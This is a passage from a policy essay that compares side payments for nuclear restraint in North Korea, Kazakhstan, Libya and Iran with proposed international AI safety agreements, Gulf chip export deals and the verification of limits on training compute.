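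Iran found even the released money hard to use. The United States kept most of its trade embargo and would not let Iranian banks clear dollars through New York. Al-Monitor (2016) reported that Lew refused even limited access to the American financial system, which deepened doubts about how Iran could reach its reserves in Asian banks. A month later Szubin (2016), speaking for the Treasury, told senators that the United States had lifted the sanctions it promised to lift and was not blocking permitted business. Both accounts can be true, because the buyer can keep its written promises and still leave the seller with much less than it expected.

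Officials in both the Obama and Trump administrations certified that Iran was complying. President Trump still withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, less than 28 months after the sanctions relief began, and brought back the sanctions. His officials objected that the relief paid for Iran's hostile activities in the region and that the deal did not restrict its ballistic missiles. Russia, China and the European parties opposed the withdrawal but could not make up for the lost relief, because American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran.

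The agreement protected the buyers much better than the seller. If Iran cheated, Lew explained, the United States could restore its sanctions within days, and no single country could block the return of UN sanctions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement* quotes a Congressional Research Service finding that the Trump administration did not use the agreement's own procedures to leave. Iran's only real protection was its ability to start enriching again. It waited a year, began to exceed the limits in 2019, and reached 60 per cent enrichment in 2021, compared with the about 90 per cent typically used in weapons.

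### Iran in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of them since. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from that month, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which much of the world's oil trade depends on.

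On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. Axios (2026) published the text that an American official read to reporters. Under that text, the United States and its regional partners would draw up a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. The United States would also immediately allow Iranian oil exports, release frozen funds, and end all sanctions on a schedule to be set in a final deal.

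Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its programme as it was. It also accepted that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to settle the rest.

The 2015 deal required Iran to carry out its nuclear commitments before it got the main sanctions relief. Under the 2026 memorandum, the United States had to begin ending its naval blockade, permitting oil sales and releasing funds before talks on the final deal could start. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport 2026) reports that the US Treasury quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August. American officials denied that signing alone would give Iran frozen assets or reconstruction money, according to *US says Iran won't get funds upfront under MoU* (Iran International 2026).

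McGurk, who had negotiated with Iran for earlier American governments, wrote in *How to read the US-Iran draft agreement* that the United States was offering remarkably much for so little. He thought Iran had used the strait to set its price. If so, part of the payment was for reopening the strait, which Iran had closed, and not for nuclear restraint.

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) reports that both sides violated it during the 60 days and gave little attention to the nuclear questions. The period ended on 17 August without a deal. Argus Media's *Iran says 60-day MOU window 'no longer relevant'* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed repeated American violations. The $300 billion plan, the largest sum on offer, depended on a final deal, so the episode doesn't show whether Iran would have complied in return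 for that money.

By early December the United States and Iran were still far apart. President Trump had said in November that the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Iran's security chief ruled out sending the country's enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that IAEA inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter. The inspectors had never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic near tunnels there that probably hold enriched uranium.

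On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said that talks were still possible if the Americans were serious, and that the June memorandum could serve as a basis for them. He also wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

ACLED's *Washington is betting on an Islamic Republic that doesn't exist* (2026) had doubted from the start that economic incentives could change Iran's position much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over* concluded that Iran's main priority was control of the strait. The offer also failed for the simpler reason that Iranian leaders had seen one agreement lose its benefits after they complied, and had then been attacked twice. An offer of $300 billion is worth much less to a government that doubts it will receive the money or survive to spend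 it.

### Payments, threats and promises of safety

No buyer in these cases relied on payment alone, so its separate effect is hard to find.

| Deal | Main payment | Pressure on the ruler | Promise of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Oil and reactors | Possible air strikes | Assurance against nuclear attack |
| Kazakhstan, 1992–95 | Aid and a uranium purchase | Risk of diplomatic isolation | Promise to respect its borders |
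| Libya, 2003 | Return to trade and diplomacy | Sanctions and the invasion of Iraq | No binding promise |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief and its own frozen funds | Sanctions and possible air strikes | No binding promise |

North Korea ended its freeze within weeks of the last oil shipments, which suggests that the payments had helped to sustain it. But President Bush had named the country part of an "axis of evil" that January and was preparing to invade Iraq, another member. North Korea would have had reason to restart its reactor even if the oil had kept coming.

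Iran gives better evidence, because the mix of pressure and reward changed over time. For years the six powers offered incentives to stop enrichment without getting a lasting agreement. Sanctions then cost Iran more than $100 billion in revenue between 2012 and 2014, according to the Council on Foreign Relations guide *What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?*, and Iran agreed to limits. Lew believed that Iran would not have negotiated otherwise, but his own department ran the sanctions, so he had an interest in saying so. Iranians had also elected a president in 2013 who wanted a deal. After 2018 the United States restored the pressure and took away the reward, and Iran enriched more. Pressure seems to have made sanctions relief valuable to Iran, but it did not produce restraint when no relief was on offer.

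Kazakhstan faced the least pressure and was the most cooperative. It also had the least to lose, so its example doesn't show that payments with so little pressure would have worked on the other three.

### How much coalition size explains

All four countries had small-coalition governments by most accounts, although Iran also held elections that mattered. The cases vary too little to show whether restraint would have cost more with a larger coalition. Ukraine, which had competitive elections, gave up its Soviet warheads at about the same time as Kazakhstan and for similar rewards, so a small coalition was evidently not necessary for that kind of deal.

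The theory does better at explaining what rulers wanted as payment. Kim Jong-un's government asked for food that it could redirect, and Gaddafi could steer oil contracts and import licences to people he trusted. In both countries, the ruler could keep the benefits within a small circle around him.

Iran is a harder case for the theory. Lew told senators that the deal would give no sanctions relief to the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that protects the regime and runs many businesses. The Guard's leaders surely belonged to the winning coalition, yet Iran complied. Lew expected most of the money to be spent on the economy, because President Rouhani had promised voters a recovery and faced more than half a trillion dollars in pressing investment needs and government obligations. Perhaps the public mattered more to Iran's rulers than the small-coalition model implies, or perhaps the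 Guard expected to profit from a growing economy while still under sanctions.

The theory leaves out deterrence, so its minimum price doesn't cover the higher risk of a foreign attack. The ruler in the opening example kept $900 million a year after paying 1,000 supporters. If that ruler values next year's dollar at 90 cents, the income is worth $9 billion today. If disarming adds a 2 per cent chance each year of losing power to an invasion, the value of next year's dollar falls to 88.2 cents, and the same income is worth about $7.6 billion. The ruler would therefore want about $1.4 billion for the added risk, compared with $5 million to compensate the supporters.

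A credible promise not to attack could save the buyer most of that sum, so it may be worth more than any aid the buyer could afford. But Kazakhstan and Ukraine received much the same assurances in Budapest, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### What other rulers may have learned from Libya

Officials in other countries quickly took the attack on Gaddafi as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons. In March 2011, days after the bombing started, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament deal as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi the same week for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that other countries had unfortunately learned from Libya and Ukraine not to give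 up nuclear weapons.

In 2018, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, suggested Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. Kim Kye-gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, angrily rejected the comparison and pointed to what had happened to Libya and Iraq. Trump then said that Kim Jong-un would stay in power under a deal, but that North Korea would probably end up like Libya without one, which made his promise of safety sound like a threat.

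These statements are good evidence of what officials wanted others to believe, but weaker evidence that Libya's experience changed anyone's policy. North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011, and Khamenei allowed Iran to make the 2015 deal four years after mocking Gaddafi. But Iran accepted different terms from Libya, which had handed over almost everything. Iran kept thousands of centrifuges and the people who knew how to build more, so it could resume the restricted work when the United States stopped paying. A ruler who took Libya's lesson seriously might still accept payment to limit a weapons program, but would prefer to freeze it rather than dismantle it, or would want the benefits first.

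Rulers' preference for reversible concessions makes deals less valuable to the buyer. Kazakhstan's irreversible transfer has lasted three decades, while the freezes in North Korea and Iran ended soon after payments stopped. If rulers now refuse to do anything irreversible, buyers can expect to pay for as long as they want the restraint.

Iran's recent experience may influence other rulers more than Libya's did. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and complied, but it lost the benefits of the deal and later came under attack without having a nuclear weapon. Nobody has attacked North Korea, which has many. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea could already shell Seoul with ordinary artillery before it had nuclear weapons, but rulers who fear an attack will probably give that difference little weight.

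### Evidence from more countries

Four well-known cases cannot show how often nuclear payments succeed. Historians write more about dramatic deals and failures than about offers that rulers turned down in private, or governments that never started a programme because they feared losing American help. The number of cases is also arbitrary, since the North Korean agreements could be counted as one failed bargain or three.

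A few studies cover many more countries. Rupal Mehta argues in *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) that rewards work best at persuading governments to abandon nuclear programmes when combined with a threat of military force. This fits Iran before 2015 better than Kazakhstan. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that countries with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to seek their own weapons. But a protector's guarantee to an ally is very different from an enemy's promise not to attack.

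Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) shows that sanctions look weak when researchers study only the countries that suffered them. Since the 1970s, when the United States began to threaten sanctions consistently, governments that depend on the United States have mostly avoided starting weapons programmes. The governments that started anyway tended to be those that sanctions could hurt least. Payments may look weak for the same reason. A ruler who badly needs Western money has reason not to begin a programme, so buyers are left bargaining with rulers who need the money less or fear an attack more.

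Small-coalition rulers may also appear often in these deals because they are more likely to have a nuclear programme to give up. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictators were more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. To test whether small-coalition rulers also accept smaller payments, researchers would need to know what each ruler received and how much reached the winning coalition, but governments rarely publish either.

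## What proposed AI safety agreements offer states that join

No AI safety agreement yet pays states to join, but researchers have proposed several that would reward members or penalise outsiders. Many borrow from nuclear arms control, where governments have offered fuel, reactors and trade in exchange for restraint. Under these proposals, as in nuclear arms control, a state could use some of the rewards to do what the agreement forbids.

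### What members would have to do

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips for weeks or months. Models trained with more calculations tend to be more capable, so most proposals set their limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. FLOP is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

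An agreement might ban training above some threshold or allow it only under licence. Developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft and report accidents. Governments would have to declare their large data centres and let inspectors in.

Most countries would give up almost nothing by promising all this, because nobody there trains models near the threshold. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of January 2025, the countries with companies at the frontier were mainly the United States and China. Companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up.

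A ruler whose country has no AI industry would join for almost no payment, but the promise would achieve little more than a dictator's signature on the torture convention. The promise is worth paying for if the country has cheap electricity and spare land, and might host developers who want to escape the rules elsewhere. Such a ruler could also start building a data centre in order to be paid to stop, much as refrigerant factories produced extra waste gas in order to be paid to destroy it.

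### What the main proposals offer

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that regulate their most powerful AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. States that refused to join would not receive them, and would also find it harder to buy advanced chips. The proposal takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons with it.

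O'Keefe leaves the contents of the package fairly open, but Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe the options in more detail. They use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or social benefits. Rich countries and AI companies could share resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers. They could also make finished AI systems cheaper abroad or share part of the profits, for instance through a global fund.

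Only some of the motives for benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues discuss involve buying compliance. Benefit sharing might also reduce poverty or help countries build their own AI. A side payment works only if the buyer can withhold it, but a donor with those other aims would have no reason to cut off a poor country because its government broke a rule on AI training.

Governments may struggle to use access to AI as a reward for joining, because access that outsiders already have gives states no reason to join. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the GovAI report, warn that markets already spread AI so widely that benefit sharing could prove redundant. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models, and prices for the most advanced models are falling fast.

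The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Owners of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a very small cluster, would have to move them to monitored sites. The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

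Members would keep today's AI applications, but their main gain would be the assurance that nobody else is building a superintelligence. This assurance is a global public good of the kind discussed at the start, and a ruler with 1,000 supporters would value it only at what it is worth to them. It might be worth a lot to them if they believed they would otherwise die. Few governments seem to believe this, so the draft relies on persuading them.

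*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) suggests that countries such as Britain, Japan and Brazil form a coalition, at first without the United States or China, and restrict trade with states outside it. As more countries joined, staying out would become more expensive, until even the United States and China preferred to join.

The reward for joining is therefore an end to restrictions that the member states imposed. This needs no aid budget, but imposing the restrictions hurts the members as well as the states outside. The first few members would suffer the most, because they would be cutting trade with nearly everyone.

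*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends what it calls a conditional treaty. The condition is danger, not payment. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk looked unacceptable. States would give up less than under the MIRI draft unless the danger became serious. But a ruler would find it harder to decide how much payment to ask for such a promise, because what the ruler gives up depends on what a foreign expert decides several years later.

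| Proposal | Main limit on members | Main reason to join |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules at home and controls on exports | A share of AI's benefits, and access to chips |
| GovAI report | Safety standards, where donors choose to require them | Chips, access to AI systems, or money |
| MIRI draft | A ban on large training runs and some research | Safety from superintelligence |
| Middle-power coalition | A ban on developing superintelligence | Escape from trade restrictions |
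| Conditional treaty | Audits, and a pause if the risk is too high | Safety, with fewer limits in the meantime |

### Who inside an autocracy would benefit

Most of these proposals focus on whether a country would be better off as a member. That is reasonable for a government that depends on the support of most adults in the country, but a ruler who depends on a small coalition will want to know what its members would get.

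| Benefit | Who would probably receive it | Usefulness to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI profits | The treasury | Very high |
| Chips | State-backed companies and the people who run them | High |
| Freedom from trade restrictions | Importers and exporters | High if they belong to the coalition |
| Defences against cyberattack | Security services and banks first, then everyone | Moderate |
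| Cheap access to AI models | Anyone with a phone | Low unless the government rations it |
| Lower risk of an AI disaster | Everyone in the world | Low |

The country in the opening example has 20 million adults and a ruler who depends on 1,000 of them. If members of an agreement got a free AI service for medical advice and schoolwork, worth $50 a year to each adult, the country would gain $1 billion a year. The ruler's 1,000 supporters would gain $50,000 of that in total, which would not make up for losing even a small military programme.

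The ruler could change this by giving one company, owned by members of the winning coalition, the sole right to sell the service. At $30 per user, the company would take in $600 million a year, and ordinary users would still be $20 a year better off than without the service. Many donors would call this corruption and try to prevent it, but a buyer that prevented it would remove the ruler's reason to comply. A deal that leaves two-fifths of the benefit with the public may be better than most of the aid-for-policy deals described earlier.

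Free access might even harm the ruler, because people could use a foreign model to read about their government's crimes or to organise against it. A government that censors the internet would want to control such a service before accepting it.

Proceeds from AI raise the usual problem of fungible aid. Chips are more unusual because they need large data centres with a great deal of electricity. In practice they go to a handful of companies, and in an autocracy the ruler usually decides which. The closest real cases are in the Gulf.

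### American chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 is developing the first gigawatt with Nvidia and other American firms. News reports described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42.

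The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi company (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Earlier on the day of the approval, Humain had said that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered less than 6 per cent of what it wanted.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department went much further for the UAE. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for advanced AI chips. The exemption also covers eight American companies with operations there, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The American law firm Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as a template for other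 Gulf states (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026).

The people who gain from these approvals are very close to the rulers. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. A side payment designed to reach a winning coalition would look much like these approvals. Because the rule lists recipients by name, the United States can also withdraw the privilege from one company without punishing the whole country.

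G42 and Humain pay for the chips. The United States only permits the sales, which costs its budget nothing and brings Nvidia revenue. In this respect, the approvals are more like lifting a sanction than giving aid.

### What the United States asked in return

Most of the known conditions concern China. G42, which once had close ties to Chinese companies, agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Humain said in 2025 that it would not buy from Huawei. These look like real policy concessions, and G42's was expensive enough that the company probably would not have made it unprompted.

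The Commerce Department said that its November 2025 approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements. Under the 2026 rule, G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. To keep it without a new application, they have to "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define that phrase. It could mean anything from a new registered address to American control, and the Emirati ruling family would presumably give up much less by changing an address.

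None of the rule's conditions concerns the safety of the AI models G42 trains. G42 may train a model of any size, and it doesn't have to test its models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. The Commerce Department's public account of the Saudi approval mentioned only security and reporting. The United States wanted its technology protected and the recipients to keep their distance from China, and it could have asked for safety rules in the same documents.

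The Commerce Department also justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department values at over $1 trillion. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to American strategy towards Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* calls it a reward, which seems right because the UAE had already helped. The UAE also has its own reasons to fear Iran, so the chips may have changed very little of what it did. Because the package served so many aims, nobody can say how much of it was given in return for any single concession.

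Leaders on the buyer's side may have private interests too. The Commerce Department said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. This doesn't prove that the investment influenced the export rule. Selectorate theory assumes that the buyer's leader wants a policy that voters will like, but that assumption is less safe when the seller can do business with the leader's relatives.

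### How many chips have arrived

By late 2026 there were still much better public figures for approvals and plans than for deliveries. Microsoft had said a year earlier that it was already running its own chips in the UAE, equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, under licences from the Biden administration. In October 2026 Humain announced plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia processors, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from the middle of 2027. The first approval is enough for all 27,000 if they are no more powerful than GB300s.

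Of the 84 megawatts of computing power in Humain's plan, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). From that part, Saudi Arabia's leaders gain rent and prestige more than AI of their own. Rent may suit rulers just as well, because they can share it among their supporters.

Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, which added some uncertainty. Analysts who spoke to Hancock expected Nvidia to honour its existing contracts, though perhaps with closer checks on who uses the chips. Members of Congress used the upheaval to press for tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. American politics could still prevent a Gulf ruler from receiving chips promised for 2027.

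### Offers from China

China makes its own offers to countries that feel left out. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government hoped to base in Shanghai. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of powerful models, so anyone can download and run them.

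China has found it harder to offer chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was trying to sell a few thousand of its older AI chips to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and was offering remote access to a stronger system in China that it could not yet export. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project using 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. American pressure may have contributed to the withdrawal, but Huawei could hardly make enough chips for China.

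The United States also competes commercially. Its American AI Exports Program gave groups of American companies 90 days from 1 April 2026 to propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign buyers. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, the winners get faster reviews of their export licences and priority for government credit. The program's stated aim is American leadership, which gives the government a reason to approve customers quickly.

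Rivalry between American and Chinese AI suppliers weakens any benefit that states receive only if they follow safety rules. Suppose access to a monitored American model is worth $50 million a year to a ruler's supporters, and a Chinese model that anyone can download is worth $40 million. Losing the American model would then cost them only $10 million a year. If complying costs them $15 million a year, the ruler will break the agreement and download the Chinese model.

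Outsiders can also get some of the benefits meant for members. The United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). A plan like Chips for Peace needs the main suppliers to agree on which states to refuse, but in 2026 the two largest suppliers were mostly looking for customers.

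### When the reward adds to the danger

A state that receives chips as payment for AI restraint can use them to do what the agreement forbids, a drawback that oil and money do not share.

The 35,000 chips in the November 2025 approval show how large the problem is. A GB300 can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the format that developers commonly use for training. Assume that a training run achieves 40 per cent of this, or 10¹⁵ a second for each chip. Together the chips would then manage 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in

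10²⁴ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 28,600 seconds

Under an agreement that requires owners to move chip clusters to monitored sites, seven of the chips shipped to the Gulf would be enough to count as a cluster. A buyer of compliance could not offer even a tiny fraction of those shipments as a reward without monitoring how the recipient used them. Under a looser treaty that only required audits, the same chips might do no harm.

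Atoms for Peace had the same problem, because civilian nuclear help could also be used to make weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they felt threatened. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power stations had not been much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because nuclear energy programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more painful.

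Miller's argument applies only partly to AI. A power station that runs on low-enriched uranium is poorly suited to making bombs, and inspectors would notice if its operator tried. But the chips that run a hospital's AI system can often also train a model, without any change to the building.

A buyer could instead pay with money or with remote access to chips or models. Suppose a ruler gives up $5 million a year by complying and receives something worth $10 million a year. As before, the ruler values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and the buyer discovers cheating after one year. The buyer then stops yearly payments or remote access. Owned chips last five years, and the buyer replaces them only if the ruler has complied. In the last column, a ruler who cheats and has computing power can also use it for forbidden training worth another $3 million a year.

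| Form of reward | Value today of complying | Value today of cheating | If the reward also helps forbidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, paid yearly | $50 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Remote access | $50 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| Owned chips | $50 million | $41 million | $53 million |

A ruler who owns the chips does slightly better by cheating than by complying, because the chips keep working after the buyer finds out and make the forbidden activity more rewarding.

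Even when a state owns its chips, the side buying its compliance keeps some leverage, because the state will want new chips as the old ones wear out or become obsolete, and will need software and spare parts from the manufacturer. Engineers have also proposed chips that report their location or stop working without a regular renewal code. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills before Congress in 2026, would require a way to verify chips' location.

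Remote access is safe only to the extent that providers know who their customers are. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around American chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centre owners now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that they will end up in China.

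*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone 2026) reports that critics had feared Beijing could end up renting computing power from G42, in the UAE. A customer who rents the chips for a few weeks can train a model, copy it home and keep it after losing access. The July approvals don't exempt anyone from American rules on how recipients use the chips, so the new restriction probably applies to G42 too.

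Access to a finished model is safer than access to chips because it adds little to a country's ability to train its own models. The provider can also offer an older or more specialised model, refuse dangerous requests, limit each customer's use and cut off the service in minutes.

Rulers will see a risk in depending on technology that other states control. Clare and colleagues note that some forms of benefit sharing would create this dependence, which the controlling states could use to coerce recipients. A ruler whose banks and hospitals run on an American model can lose access to it in a dispute unrelated to AI. After Iran lost its sanctions relief, a cautious ruler would ask for chips inside the country and would accept remote access only if paid more. Letting American companies run their own chips in Abu Dhabi is a compromise, since the companies control the software and the UAE controls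 the building and the electricity.

Money avoids most of these problems. A small-coalition ruler can use it more easily than any other benefit, and Clare and colleagues also find it the most flexible form for recipients. It adds to AI capability only if the ruler can spend it on chips, so the buyer still has to watch the chip market. Payments are also harder for the buyer to approve, because $10 million a year for a dictator needs a line in the budget, while governments can approve chip sales without asking voters for anything.

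### What inspectors could tell a buyer

A buyer who pays for restraint has to know whether the ruler is complying. Two long studies from 2025 give fairly hopeful assessments of whether this is possible. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check rules on data centres with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They expect that states could eventually combine these methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once, but much of the equipment still needs development.

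In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues assume that a state would spend heavily to evade checks. They still conclude that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology if they prepare in advance.

Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, check their serial numbers against the manufacturer's records and measure their electricity use. They could probably tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model by the pattern of data passing between chips. They could also ask the developer to keep records of a run and then repeat small parts of it to see whether the results match. These checks would let the buyer confirm that the chips at that site were used roughly as their owner said.

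Activity elsewhere is harder to monitor. Suppose a country has 500,000 GB300 chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The missing 10,000 could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A 2 per cent accounting error, which would be trivial in most industries, is therefore enough to allow the MIRI draft's limit to be broken many times in a month.

Current records fall far short of that. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule, which left a gap in American controls for about a year. In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips even where they operate abroad. The manufacturers and the American government had ample opportunity to count the chips that passed through the gap, but Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that nobody is sure how many there were. One person in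 the supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

Chips that companies have already sold are the main difficulty, but the problem shrinks over time. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments could register every new chip. Older chips would matter less as they failed or became outdated. A buyer might be fairly confident about the total number of chips within five years or so, but not in the first year of an agreement.

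Better training methods make a limit on computing power less effective over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 23 times as many. The danger could therefore grow even while inspectors found full compliance with the limit. For this reason the MIRI draft also bans some research, but that ban is far harder to check because a few people with ordinary computers can do a lot of the research.

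Inspectors can't find every copy of a finished model either, because its weights fit on a few hard drives. A state that has trained or stolen a model can hide it far more easily than a warhead. Destroying a model therefore can't be an irreversible act like the one that made Kazakhstan's bargain so easy to verify. The nearest equivalent is shipping chips abroad or destroying them, which inspectors can watch.

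This suggests that a buyer should pay for activity in large, declared data centres, and in a form it can stop. The earlier calculations showed that a secure ruler is cheap to keep compliant if the buyer can detect cheating within a year. But training a forbidden model might take only a few weeks, in which case detection after a year would come too late to prevent the harm, even if the threat of losing payments is enough to deter a sensible ruler from starting.

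### Where governments stand

Governments have discussed AI safety mostly at summits, starting at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and have produced non-binding statements. In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the dialogue as a place to negotiate benefit sharing. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it covers human rights and democracy and does not limit AI training.

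The most ambitious current effort is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026. Britain hopes to agree it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

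Britain's proposal for international AI standards is only days old and has no agreed text. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is to publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is prioritising these standards over a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it can't yet offer its own rules as a model.

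So far Britain has offered other countries only the capabilities and expertise of the AI Security Institute. These could be valuable to a government that wants to test AI models but doesn't know how. They would make it easier to comply with an agreement, but would give a ruler's supporters nothing they could spend or sell. The offer may be enough to persuade a democracy that is worried about AI to join.

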